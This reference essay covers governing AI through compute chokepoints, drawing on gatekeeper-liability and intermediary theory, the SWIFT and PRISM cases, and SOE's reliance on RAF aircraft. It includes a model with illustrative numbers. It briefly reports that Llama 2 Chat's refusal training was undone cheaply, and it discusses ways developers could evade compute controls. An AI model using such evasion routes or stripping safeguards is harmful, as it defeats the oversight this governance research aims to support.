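# Governing dangerous capabilities by controlling chokepoints owned by others

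## Controlling a capability through something another body owns

Governments sometimes want to restrain a capability that they cannot reliably inspect or command. A secret service may hide its plans from its ministers, and an AI company knows far more than any regulator about the system it is building. But most capabilities depend on other resources. A service that raids foreign territory needs aircraft, and a company that trains large AI models needs data centres full of specialised chips. If another body owns these resources, a government can work through that body, for example by asking the air force where its planes are going or telling the owner of the chips which customers it may serve.

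Three bodies take part in such an arrangement. The *authority*, such as a cabinet or an export-control agency, wants the capability controlled. The *holder* has the capability or is building it. The *owner* has the *means of delivery*, which is whatever turns the capability into an effect in the world. The means of delivery becomes a *chokepoint* when the holder needs it, few bodies own it and replacing it costs a great deal.

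Suppose a country's secret service has agents, explosives and good maps, but no aircraft. It can plan any raid it likes, but to carry one out it must borrow a plane from the air force, which answers to the cabinet. Here the cabinet is the authority, the secret service is the holder and the air force is the owner. Ministers may never learn what happens inside the service's headquarters, but they can find out where the planes go. The example is invented, though Britain's wartime Special Operations Executive and the American CIA both relied on military aircraft for some of their work.

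### What control of the means allows

Control of the aircraft lets the cabinet learn something about the service's plans. The service has to give the air force a date, a destination and a load when it requests a plane, even if it tells ministers nothing. The cabinet can also attach conditions, such as allowing planes only for raids that a minister has approved in writing, or banning flights across a particular border. It can refuse a plane outright, or withdraw support midway by stopping the supply flights on which agents in the field depend. Withdrawal is the most awkward of these powers because the agents suffer first, and a cabinet that would happily have refused a raid beforehand may be unwilling to strand agents already in the field.

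Ordinary regulation already uses private companies in this way. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point to airlines, which keep records on passengers, check their identities and turn some away, and to banks, which have similar duties over flows of money. They propose a comparable role for the companies that supply computing power to AI developers. A provider would record how much computing power each customer uses, verify who the customer is and what sort of work it runs, and cut off customers that break the rules. It would also guard customers' AI models against theft, a duty with no real counterpart in the air-force example, because a thief could run a stolen model somewhere else.

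Conditions on access can be quite specific. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) suggest that a developer planning a large deployment might have to submit audit results before it gets the computing power. They would have regulators set the rule and the provider only enforce it, since a company that sells access has a reason to grant too much.

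### Other ways to hold a capability in check

The cabinet could instead regulate the service directly, by writing rules for it, demanding reports and punishing officers who disobey. Direct regulation can cover matters that don't involve aircraft, such as whom the service recruits, and it needs no third body. But the cabinet would learn mostly what the service chose to report. Heim and colleagues see the same problem in AI, where oversight often relies on what companies report about themselves, and they propose control through providers as a supplement to rules for developers. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) think that penalties after the event will suit many of the harms AI causes. They would reserve advance controls on computing power for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards.

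The authority could also own the means itself. The United States, Britain and the European Union have all invested in public computing facilities for AI. The American and British schemes aim to help academics and others who cannot match the large companies' resources, not to restrain developers. A developer that dislikes the terms of a public facility can also rent elsewhere. To restrain developers through ownership, a government would need to own most of the supply of computing power, which would be very expensive and would concentrate considerable economic and political power in its hands.

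An authority can also lock the capability itself. Permissive action links keep a nuclear weapon unusable until authorised people unlock it, whoever physically holds it, so the authority depends much less on anyone's cooperation. AI models are harder to lock. The nearest equivalent is perhaps the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but Sastry and colleagues report that researchers undid this training in Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had released for download, with one chip and $200. A lock on the chip might hold better. The chip would carry a digital licence that the regulator renews, and it would slow down or stop if the licence lapsed. Sastry and colleagues describe this kind of mechanism as highly speculative.

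### Four conditions

Control through the means of delivery depends on four conditions. The holder must need the means. The owner must cooperate with the authority. The owner must also be able to see how the holder uses the means. Finally, *substitution*, in which the holder acquires its own means or finds another owner, must be difficult.

Each of these could fail for the cabinet. The service may find that a fishing boat works as well as a plane. The head of the air force may be an old friend of the head of the service. The crates may be sealed before loading, so that the pilot knows only the drop zone. Or the service may quietly buy a small airline.

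Some of these failures do more damage than others. If the holder can use a boat instead, the aircraft give the cabinet no control over it. But substitution usually takes time, so even a chokepoint that the holder eventually escapes may delay the holder for years. An air force that cannot see inside the crates can still refuse to fly, but it must then refuse harmless operations along with dangerous ones, and a cabinet that wants some of those operations will soon tire of refusing. Whether an owner will cooperate is harder to judge in advance because owners have their own interests, a problem central to formal theories of delegation.

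### Chips, data centres and rented compute

For AI, the means is *compute*, the processing power used to train and run models. Much of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. During training, the chips process enormous amounts of text, images or other data to repeatedly adjust the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Running the finished model, called *inference*, means applying these weights to new input, such as a user's question. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a US commission on China wrote for Congress, notes that training is often the most compute-intensive part of building a model.

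Training a leading model takes at least thousands of these chips, joined by fast networks and housed in data centres with large supplies of power and cooling. Most developers rent all this from a *cloud provider*, an arrangement that US rules call infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The customer sends instructions over a network, the provider's chips carry them out, and no hardware changes hands. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites earlier official advice that this service fell outside US export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. A rule of November 2026 departs from that position for some foreign customers.

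Here the authority is a government, the holder is an AI developer and the owner is a cloud provider. The holder and the owner can be the same company, since Google, Meta and Amazon own data centres and also develop AI. Heim and colleagues want a provider's duties to apply in these cases too, so that a firm cannot avoid them by describing its use of compute as internal. But a company that keeps records on itself is a weak check on its own conduct, and control through the owner then comes close to regulating the developer directly.

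### Why compute is a candidate

AI developers do seem to need compute. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Computing performance per dollar doubled only every two years or more, so developers kept up the pace by spending more and linking more chips together. They did this because measured performance in training improves fairly predictably as compute, data and model size increase.

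AI also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than any of these because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few suppliers produce it.

Large data centres are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip for data centres, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The largest facilities cost up to several billion dollars, need permits and power connections, and mostly show up on satellite images, although a determined builder could put one underground or inside another industrial plant. An outside observer cannot see what the chips are computing, so the authority needs the owner to check and report whether a data centre is training an AI model or doing something unrelated.

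Chips are excludable because whoever possesses one can stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it. A chip's capacity is also finite, so one customer's work uses capacity that is unavailable to others at the same time. Published ideas have neither property. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, and anyone can copy a downloaded paper at almost no cost.

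The authority can count chips and measure the performance of each one, but nobody can make a similar calculation for the talent of a research team. The US export-control measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. The threshold in the November rule is 12 million TPP (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), which about 760 H100s would reach.

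The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues cite figures from 2023 or earlier in which Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing outside China. By contrast, they point out, each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, still describes chip production as extremely concentrated, and judges it considerably easier to track new chips than to find those already distributed.

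### Where the comparison with aircraft is weak

Compute helps build a capability as well as deliver it, whereas the aircraft in the example only delivers what the service can already do. Before training, the owner of the compute therefore has more power than the air force, because a service without a plane still has its agents and its plan, while a developer without compute has no model. This changes once training ends, because the model is then a file that people can copy. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, at around one terabyte, and estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. A cloud provider that refuses to run the model has little effect on somebody who already has a copy and a small cluster.

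Sastry and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they compare compute with uranium. Knowing how to design a nuclear weapon has often not been enough to build one, since the builder still needs the material. Published weights, by contrast, let users skip the expensive step of training a model. Barnett therefore thinks that preventing the training of a dangerous model would be far less burdensome than containing one afterwards, which would mean monitoring even small clusters.

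A chokepoint's owner keeps some control over mass deployment even after it has lost control over a single copy of a model. One copy needs little hardware, but a service with millions of users needs thousands of chips. Industry estimates collected by Sastry and colleagues attribute most AI computing to running models rather than training them. How much this control helps depends on the danger, since someone who wants a model to help design a pathogen may need only a handful of answers.

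Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more compute for each task, for instance by letting it reason for longer or choose among many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a way to avoid any rule that counts only training compute. The model's holder still needs chips, though, and Barnett notes that if dangerous results require a lot of extra compute, only large clusters may be able to supply it.

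The compute needed to reach a given level of ability also falls each year, by a factor of between 3 and 60 according to estimates Barnett cites. This has no obvious parallel in aircraft. Even at the slowest of those rates, a training run that occupies 10,000 chips today would need about 370 of the same chips for the same length of time three years later. Developers can also save compute by training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, or by adjusting an existing model for a new purpose. Such adjustment typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

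Sastry and colleagues reply that the most advanced models keep needing more compute even as older models need less, so the owners of large data centres keep their leverage over the leading developers. This is a good answer if the danger comes from whichever models are most advanced, but a weaker one if it comes from a fixed ability, because people will eventually be able to get that ability using hardware that nobody monitors. Control of compute will then have affected when people get it and who gets it first.

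## What theory says about when this control works

Owners often earn money from the holders they are supposed to restrain, and holders look for ways to do without the owners. Lawyers and political scientists studied both problems long before anyone proposed governing AI through its computing power. The lawyers mostly studied how to make an auditor or an employer refuse to help a wrongdoer. Political scientists have studied regulators that depend on other bodies to do their work, and states that use financial and communications networks against their rivals.

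### Giving the owner a reason to refuse

Suppose a company wants to sell shares using false accounts and needs an accountant to approve the accounts. The managers may make a fortune if the fraud succeeds, but the accountant only earns a fee, so a penalty too small to deter the managers may still persuade the accountant to refuse. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) uses the term *gatekeeper liability* for penalties on private parties who could have disrupted misconduct by withholding their cooperation. He notes that such liability usually supplements direct punishment of the wrongdoer and raises the same questions of practicality and cost as any other kind of enforcement.

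Gatekeeper liability works only if the wrongdoer cannot easily do without the gatekeeper. If another accountant will sign, the first one's refusal delays the company by only a few days. The gatekeeper must also be able to recognise the misconduct at a reasonable cost. In the air-force example, gatekeeper liability would mean punishing the head of the air force when one of his planes drops saboteurs where the cabinet has forbidden it.

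A gatekeeper refuses to help and a whistleblower reports what it has seen, but some proposals combine the two roles. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) discusses a scheme by Gadinis and Mangels, modelled on the rules against money laundering, that would require gatekeepers to tell regulators about any client conduct they suspect. They would not have to do anything more to stop it, and existing liability would remain in place. Reporting costs the gatekeeper less than refusing, because it can keep the client. But a report achieves little unless the authority can act on it in time to prevent the harm.

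*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* also argues that anyone who wants to make gatekeepers liable should show that this achieves the same deterrence at lower cost than punishing the guilty individuals or their company, which depends on conditions that are complex and hard to establish. This objection is strong for ordinary corporate fraud, where regulators can sue the company. It is weaker when the wrongdoer is a secret service that hides its plans from its own ministers, because they can't punish it directly unless they find out what it did.

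Large transactions raise another problem because they involve several gatekeepers. A bank, a law firm and an auditor may each see only an innocent-looking part of a deal, so none of them suspects anything unless they pool what they know. The article still calls the reporting scheme promising and proposes extending it to deal with this fragmentation. A developer could exploit the same gap by splitting its work among several cloud providers.

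Gatekeepers may also cheat. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers* points out that the skills a gatekeeper uses to detect wrongdoing also help it evade its own duties and hide this from the government. The article's main case is immigration enforcement, where governments have repeatedly failed to turn employers into gatekeepers. Kraakman had mentioned proposals to penalise employers for hiring illegal immigrants as one example of this kind of liability. An employer is a poor gatekeeper if it is eager to hire the workers it is supposed to turn away. The article proposes rewarding other people for exposing the gatekeeper, including informants, victims and even the wrongdoers it was supposed to stop. A cloud provider's staff might similarly report the company to an export-control agency, if they know which customers it should have refused.

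### Owners that are useful and hard to command

Gatekeeper liability treats the owner as a business that responds to penalties, but many owners also have their own goals and expertise. An air force, for example, has its own traditions and a war to fight, and it may understand the risks of a flight far better than the cabinet does. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes regulation as a relationship among a regulator who makes the rule, a target whose conduct the rule addresses, and an intermediary who stands between them (RIT). In a chokepoint arrangement, the authority is the regulator, the owner is the intermediary and the holder is the target.

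Besides refusing service, intermediaries in this model can supply expertise, tell the regulator how a rule works in practice, monitor the target and help the parties trust each other. They bring their own capabilities, authority and legitimacy, according to AAPSS (2017), the American academy whose journal published the model, and the regulator does not have to be a state. The roles that Heim and colleagues propose for cloud providers would fit this description.

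The model is better at identifying what to examine than at forecasting results. *Enriching the RIT framework*, a companion article by Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, moves some way towards forecasting. It stresses that intermediaries pursue diverse goals, that it matters who selects them and how, and that relationships change over time. Selection is important for compute because an AI developer can usually choose its cloud provider, whereas a secret service has to use its own country's air force. If some providers ask fewer questions than others, the developers with the most to hide will tend to choose them. An authority can counter this by imposing the same duties on every provider within its reach.

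The companion article also considers chains of intermediaries. A government may instruct a chip manufacturer, which sells to a data-centre company, which rents to a reseller, which serves the developer. Each company knows its immediate customer better than the government does, but the manufacturer at the top may know nothing about the developer at the bottom.

An authority that can choose its intermediary must also trade competence against control, because more competent intermediaries are harder to control. *Competence versus control* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2019) calls this the *governor's dilemma*. Suppose the cabinet distrusts the air force and sets up a small flying unit under its own staff. The unit will do as ministers say, but it has few planes and little experience, and its officers may not notice that a load of "farm machinery" weighs too much. The air force would notice,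 but it is so important to the country's defence that ministers will hesitate to dismiss its commanders for one forbidden flight.

The largest cloud providers are in a similar position to the air force. They have engineers who could recognise a suspicious customer, and governments rely on them for other purposes. A small public facility would be more obedient, but most developers would never need to use it. The dilemma therefore predicts that control can fail either because an obedient intermediary does the job badly or because a capable one does it as it sees fit.

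The choice may be less stark than this. According to Biermann and Rittberger (2020), in *The Governor's Dilemma*, the European Union has often combined specialised agencies with networks of regulators to ease the trade-off between competence and control, although people often assume it must choose between them. Aviation safety is one of their two cases. By analogy, an authority could keep a small expert body to check what the large owners report. The analogy is limited because the European bodies exist to regulate, while a cloud provider exists to sell computing.

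*Beyond opportunism*, a 2021 article by Abbott and his co-authors, looks beyond self-interest to the loyalty of intermediaries. Loyalty can soften the dilemma, since a commander who shares the cabinet's aims needs little supervision. But if the commander is loyal to the secret service instead, his competence makes him more dangerous to the cabinet.

### Power over a hub

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Farrell and Newman start from the owner's position in a network, rather than from how an authority can persuade or punish the owner. A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. Farrell and Newman argue that economic networks tend to grow unevenly. A new bank gains most by joining the messaging system that other banks already use, so the largest system attracts the most newcomers and becomes a hub. Leaving is then difficult because a bank that leaves alone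 loses contact with its partners, and persuading all of them to move together is even harder.

Companies build hubs for efficiency, but a state with legal or physical authority over a hub can use it for other purposes. The state can collect the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could watch everyone else. It can also limit or penalise others' use of the hub (the *chokepoint effect*). Farrell and Newman predict that a state will do both only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and suitable domestic institutions, such as an agency with the legal power to demand records. Where several states share jurisdiction, they may have to act together.

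Their main case is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. It linked about 500 firms in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions by 2016. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that combats money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was like a telephone operator and that officials should ask the banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records. Resisting was especially hard for SWIFT because it kept a copy of them in Virginia, and it secretly supplied data to help trace terrorists' money.

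The chokepoint effect followed in 2012. A US Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT if it continued to serve Iranian banks. The European Union, under American pressure and worried about Iran's nuclear programme, then banned SWIFT from serving the banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Iran later made lifting these measures a priority in the nuclear negotiations.

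Farrell and Newman doubt that the EU would have acted without the United States, and think the United States might have struggled against united European opposition. Their account of 2018 makes the second judgement less certain. That year the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement and threatened new restrictions. Despite EU resistance, SWIFT delisted major Iranian institutions, saying publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. So a chokepoint owner exposed to two authorities may obey whichever can hurt it more.

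Much of the internet's traffic passes through American companies and facilities, and the United States used this position extensively for surveillance. Under the PRISM programme, it could compel technology companies to hand over records about foreigners. It also copied data from cables, including some companies' internal traffic, without those companies' knowledge. An authority can therefore sometimes see what passes through an owner's property without the owner's agreement. But the United States rarely tried to cut other countries off, because it had few legal means of making internet companies do so and successive administrations believed that an open internet served American interests.

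These two cases make the mechanism credible, but Farrell and Newman offer them as a plausibility probe, not a full test. Both involve American power over unusually centralised networks, so they cannot show how often such control fails elsewhere. Older work on globalisation gives some reason to doubt the theory. Keohane and Nye expected networks to have several hubs and to become less lopsided over time, while Slaughter emphasised the power states gain by working together. Farrell and Newman reply that finance and the internet moved towards a few hubs, although many people had expected both to disperse power. They accept that the theory does not apply everywhere. International oil markets, for example, have enough suppliers that no state controls a chokepoint.

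In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines the term more broadly, as any actor exploiting its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. This would include a company that uses a hub it owns for its own ends. An authority should consider that possibility before asking such a company for help.

Farrell and Newman described cloud providers as central hubs in 2019, but computing power is concentrated for different reasons than bank messaging. A bank needs the messaging system that its partners use, whereas an AI developer gains little from sharing a provider with other developers. It can move on its own if it finds enough chips elsewhere and can afford to switch. Lock-in is therefore weaker in the rental market for compute than it is for SWIFT. Control of compute relies more on the cost of large data centres and the small number of firms that make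 advanced chips.

### Building around the hub

Farrell and Newman also explain how this power could weaken. States stay in a network only while its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and a state that uses a hub against others makes the network worse for them. Its targets may then isolate themselves, build alternatives, or even try to reshape the network to make the other side vulnerable. Farrell and Newman add in a note that companies may also leave when state control costs them more than the network is worth.

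They give several examples. Before the First World War, Britain held a near monopoly over international communications and planned to use it to disrupt its enemies' economies. Germany tried to develop wireless technology in response to Britain's hold on submarine cables. China's government seriously reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips when the United States excluded the Chinese company ZTE from global supply chains. Western threats to cut Russia off from SWIFT preceded reports of Russian interest in a payment system based on a blockchain, a shared ledger that needs no central operator. European politicians began to discuss payment channels of their own after the American measures of 2018.

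Most of these examples show that a state wanted to escape, and fewer show that it succeeded. Farrell and Newman thought it unclear whether the EU could build the institutions it needed, and expected its first efforts to have a limited effect. They expected change to be slow because of network lock-in. They worried more about allies than about adversaries, because the western European allies control important nodes or could credibly set up alternatives. The examples therefore give good support to the claim that using a chokepoint makes others want to build around it. How fast they can do so depends on the technology and on money, and for AI that has to be measured.

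### A model with invented numbers

The theories share two comparisons: the holder weighs staying against leaving, and the owner weighs obedience against profit. The following model is this reference's own illustration of them. Let K be the yearly burden that the authority's control places on the holder, including delays, paperwork and the value of projects it has to abandon. Let s be the cost of substitution, meaning the extra amount the holder would pay each year to use its cheapest alternative. The holder stays only while

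K < s.

The authority therefore cannot impose a burden greater than s for long, however good its reasons. If s is $100 million a year, the authority can demand audits and forbid some projects, as long as the total burden stays below $100 million a year.

The cheapest alternative determines s. Suppose building and running its own data centre would cost a developer an extra $100 million a year, but a foreign provider outside the authority's reach would charge only $15 million more than the present one. Then s is $15 million, but it rises to $100 million if the foreign government adopts the same rules. An agreement between two governments can therefore affect s more than a change in the price of a data centre.

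The owner makes a separate calculation. Let M be the profit it would lose by enforcing the rule against a customer, q the chance that the authority finds out about a lapse, and F the penalty. An owner that cares only about money enforces the rule only if

q × F > M.

With M = $30 million and q = 10 per cent, the penalty F must exceed $300 million. That threshold falls to $60 million if the authority discovers half of all lapses and rises to $1.5 billion if it discovers one in fifty. Rewards for informants help by raising q, which lowers the penalty needed.

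Fines also have limited deterrent effect because an owner cannot pay more than it has. A small reseller with assets of $50 million and a 10 per cent chance of discovery faces an expected loss of at most $5 million, so it will take a forbidden customer worth $30 million whatever fine the law prescribes. To deter it, the authority would have to threaten its managers with prison or make its larger supplier liable for its violations.

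The two comparisons affect each other. If the holder has nowhere else to go, it will probably accept the restrictions and keep paying, so the owner loses little by enforcing them. If a rival is ready to take the customer, the owner risks losing the whole $30 million. Easy substitution therefore weakens the authority in two ways: the holder will tolerate less of a burden, and the owner will be more reluctant to impose one.

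Now suppose s starts at $100 million and falls by 30 per cent a year because chips become cheaper or more providers enter the market. The table shows when the holder leaves under a heavier and a lighter burden.

| Year | s ($ million) | K = $40 million | K = $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | stays | stays |
| 1 | 70 | stays | stays |
| 2 | 49 | stays | stays |
| 3 | 34 | leaves | stays |
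| 4 | 24 | leaves | stays |
| 5 | 17 | leaves | leaves |

Halving the burden keeps the holder for two more years. The authority could also reduce K every year to keep it below s, but by year 5 it could ask for very little. It has to choose between strict control for a short time and mild control for longer. If the danger is greatest in the next two years, strict control may be better.

The table probably makes the authority's position look better than it is. Building a data centre takes time, so a holder that expects to leave in year 3 may start construction in year 1. Its behaviour in years 1 and 2 will look like compliance to the authority. Once the holder has paid for the building and the chips, it cannot recover most of that money, and a milder rule will no longer bring the holder back.

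### Where the model goes wrong

SWIFT's conduct fits the owner's half of the model fairly well. In 1992 the Task Force had no penalty to threaten, and SWIFT refused. In 2012 the penalty was potentially enormous, and anyone could have seen whether the Iranian banks were still connected, so q was close to 1. M was small because SWIFT had only 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions as users in 2010. An owner interested only in money would have disconnected them.

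But SWIFT's argument in 1992 was about what kind of organisation it was, which the model leaves out. Some owners will turn away a profitable customer because they dislike what it does. Others will serve a customer at some risk because they believe in its cause, or because the commander and the head of the service fought in the same regiment. Such owners may not react to F at all. The model also omits the authority's own reluctance, which explains much of the American restraint over the internet.

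A holder can respond only to a burden it knows about, so undetected surveillance adds nothing to K. The Treasury could thus read SWIFT's records without giving anyone a reason to leave. Exposure adds the whole burden at once, as the United States found in 2013 when Edward Snowden, a former contractor, released documents about its surveillance. Secrecy also prevents the authority from openly refusing anything on the basis of what it has learned.

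The model's most serious omission for AI is that an owner willing to enforce the rule may not be able to tell which customers are breaking it. Suppose that 10 of a provider's 1,000 customers are doing forbidden work. The provider's test flags 9 of them, but also flags 5 per cent of the innocent customers, or about 50. Only about 15 per cent of the flagged customers are guilty. A provider that fears a $300 million penalty may drop all 59, and a higher penalty would make it drop more innocent customers without improving the test. The authority could instead punish providers only for failing to run prescribed checks. This would better protect innocent customers, but providers would have little reason to look for anything the checks do not cover.

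## Covert services that depended on military aircraft

Winston Churchill's government set up Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE) in July 1940 to organise sabotage and armed resistance in countries that Germany had occupied. SOE had agents, training schools, forgers and a few boats, but it never had an air force. To drop saboteurs or rifles into France, it had to borrow planes from the Royal Air Force (RAF) or, later in the war, from the Americans. The CIA was in a similar position when it began covert operations in 1948, but within a few years it secretly owned an airline.

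### Who directed SOE and who lent the planes

Hugh Dalton directed SOE until February 1942, when Lord Selborne succeeded him. Both were ministers outside the War Cabinet and answered to its defence committee and to Churchill. Parliament could not question them about SOE because its existence was secret. According to Foot's *SOE in France* (1966), a government-sponsored history based on SOE's surviving files, Dalton had to keep the Chiefs of Staff informed of his plans, but only in general terms.

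The Chiefs of Staff, who headed the navy, army and air force, decided SOE's role in the war. According to Ritchie's *Air Power and Special Operations*, their early directive covered mainly small-scale sabotage and subversion. In May 1942 they told SOE to organise resistance movements as well, but to avoid large risings until the time was right. Charles Portal, Chief of the Air Staff from October 1940, was one of the Chiefs. The War Cabinet and the Chiefs of Staff were therefore the authority, SOE was the holder and the RAF was the owner, but through Portal the RAF also helped decide how much SOE should do.

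Requests for flights came from the SOE section responsible for the destination country, which also briefed the agent and proposed a dropping ground. SOE's air liaison staff then had to persuade a small branch of the Air Ministry's intelligence directorate to accept the ground. If several SOE flights were due on the same night, SOE ranked them itself. Officially, SOE never dealt directly with the airfields.

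Through this procedure the RAF learned where and when each plane was going and roughly what weight it would carry, but not always the purpose of the flight. SOE packed its own containers, and Foot describes Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, as reluctant to lend planes for purposes that nobody seemed keen to explain to him. The two sides also disagreed about how much flying SOE received. In July 1943 Portal reckoned that SOE got fifteen flights for every one that went to other secret services, while SOE's director put the ratio at seven to one.

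The RAF also had no financial reason to fly for SOE. SOE did not have to pay for many of the RAF's services, so each flight used a bomber and a trained crew for the night and earned the RAF nothing.

### How the allotment of aircraft set the scale

The RAF formed its first flight for secret work in August 1940. The flight had two Lysanders, small planes that could land in a field, and two more in reserve. Until August 1941 SOE could call on no more than five aircraft in England. The number reached 27 by November 1942 and at least 36 by the spring of 1944. The following table gives yearly totals from Foot's figures for France. The totals cover only successful sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) and include American flights and those from Mediterranean bases.

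| Year | Successful sorties to France | Stores carried (tons) | Agents carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 22 | 1.5 | 37 |
| 1942 | 93 | 23 | 155 |
| 1943 | 625 | 586 | 223 |
| 1944, to September | 6,758 | 9,875 | at least 1,369 |

SOE had hoped to grow much faster. In July 1941 Dalton told Churchill that it could have 3,000 Frenchmen in sabotage groups and a secret army of 24,000 ready by the autumn of 1942. This would take 1,200 sorties, even though each group of seven saboteurs would get only one sub-machine gun, six pistols, a few knives and grenades, and enough explosive for a year. The Chiefs of Staff's planners thought it unsound to give up bombing for these sorties. The Chiefs doubted that the weapons would reach the right people, or that secret armies could achieve much against well-equipped troops. Portal agreed to enlarge the existing flight into a squadron and did so within a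 fortnight. By the end of 1942 the RAF had flown 115 successful sorties to France for SOE, less than a tenth of what Dalton had wanted.

Portal thought SOE's work was a poor use of bombers, though he did not think it was wrong or especially dangerous. He used to tell one of SOE's senior officers that bombing was a gilt-edged investment and SOE a gamble that might turn out to be a gold mine or worthless. In July 1943 he asked the other Chiefs of Staff how much they were prepared to give up for it. He supported more flights to the Balkans, where he expected immediate results, and opposed any more to western Europe, where he thought an uprising could not succeed until the following year.

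There were arguments even over the aircraft that SOE did get. Crews needed moonlight to find a field by map, so the planes could fly secret missions for only part of each month. Portal complained in April 1942 that they would be of no use for the other three weeks, and wanted to use them for ordinary bombing in between. SOE objected that it would lose expert crews over Germany and that the planes would be under repair when the moon returned. Dalton could not give the special squadrons orders, but Ritchie reports that Harris called them "Mr Dalton's private air force".

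Factors other than aircraft also limited SOE's work. About two-fifths of the sorties to France failed, most often because the people meant to meet the plane did not appear, and parachutes ran so short in the summer of 1943 that SOE expected to restrict its drops. But the allotment of aircraft clearly did hold SOE back when its requests exceeded the available sorties, sometimes by as many as a hundred a month, nearly all of them for France.

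SOE had no good substitute for military aircraft. Boats could carry people, but they brought in very few weapons before the end of the fighting. Three times SOE hid stores off the coast of Brittany or among the rocks on shore, but its agents reached none of them in time. Fishermen found two of the hoards. One fisherman told the Germans, and the others shared out the weapons among their friends. Boats landed no substantial amount until September 1944, when most of France was already free. They then brought some 125 tons, compared with the more than 10,000 tons that aircraft delivered.

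The RAF's control of the bombers thus limited the scale of SOE's operations far more than their nature. It gave the War Cabinet a way to keep subversion small, and by the end of September 1940 the War Cabinet had decided that subversion should only supplement the regular war. But the Air Staff would have been just as reluctant to spare bombers for a harmless organisation. If the bombers had not been needed elsewhere, this restraint would largely have disappeared.

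### Portal's objection to Operation Savanna

In one early case the head of the RAF did object to the operation itself. At the end of 1940 the Air Ministry asked SOE to attack Kampfgeschwader 100, a German bomber unit based near Vannes in Brittany. The unit found British targets by following radio beams and lit fires to guide other bombers to them. Its pilots reportedly travelled to their airfield every evening in two buses. SOE's plan, Operation Savanna, was to parachute in a party of French soldiers to ambush the buses.

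Portal and Harris, then his deputy, tried to insist that the men wear uniform. On 1 February 1941 Portal wrote to Gladwyn Jebb, SOE's chief executive officer, that dropping a spy was a time-honoured practice, but that dropping men in civilian clothes to kill members of the enemy's forces was new, and the RAF should have nothing to do with such "assassins". Portal evidently accepted that the German pilots might die, since his own ministry had asked for the attack, but he objected to the disguise and to his crews' part in it.

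SOE also had to win over General de Gaulle, whose men would carry out the ambush, but it would not tell him the full details. By the time it had dealt with both problems, the February moon had gone, and bad weather followed. Five men dropped near Vannes on 15 March 1941, six weeks after Portal's letter. They soon found that the pilots had stopped using the buses and now travelled by car in twos and threes, which made the ambush impossible. Foot does not say when this changed, so it is unclear whether SOE missed its target because of the delay.

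The leader, Captain Bergé, sent his men to reconnoitre instead. A submarine collected him and one companion in early April, and he brought back details of curfews, ration cards and railway travel that SOE had been seeking for months. The operation killed nobody, but it showed that agents could parachute into occupied France, move about and get out.

Portal's objection delayed Savanna but did not stop it. He could presumably have refused to provide the plane. But his own ministry had asked for the operation, and the target was an enemy unit that was helping to burn British cities. An owner with its own reasons for wanting an operation is in a weak position to veto it. From this one request, Portal also learned who would be on the plane, what they would wear and whom they meant to kill. He could not have judged most later flights this way, because a bomber might carry only containers to a field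 in Burgundy.

SOE also depended on the RAF in a more ordinary way, for specially fitted aircraft. The loss of one delayed its next attack, on a power station at Pessac, near Bordeaux. A party of Poles set out in April, but an electrical fault released their containers too early and their plane crashed on its return. The RAF had fitted no other plane to drop containers, so SOE had to wait for it to modify one before sending three of de Gaulle's men in May. In June they and a fourth man, who had stayed in France after Savanna, destroyed six of the station's eight main transformers, which raised SOE's standing in London.

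### Deciding whom to supply in Yugoslavia

In Yugoslavia, allotting aircraft became part of a political choice between two competing resistance movements, the royalist and mostly Serb Chetniks under Draža Mihailović and the communist Partisans under Josip Broz Tito. SOE at first supported the Chetniks, but by early 1943 its staff were divided, because Mihailović seemed to be doing little fighting and some of his forces appeared to be working with the Italians.

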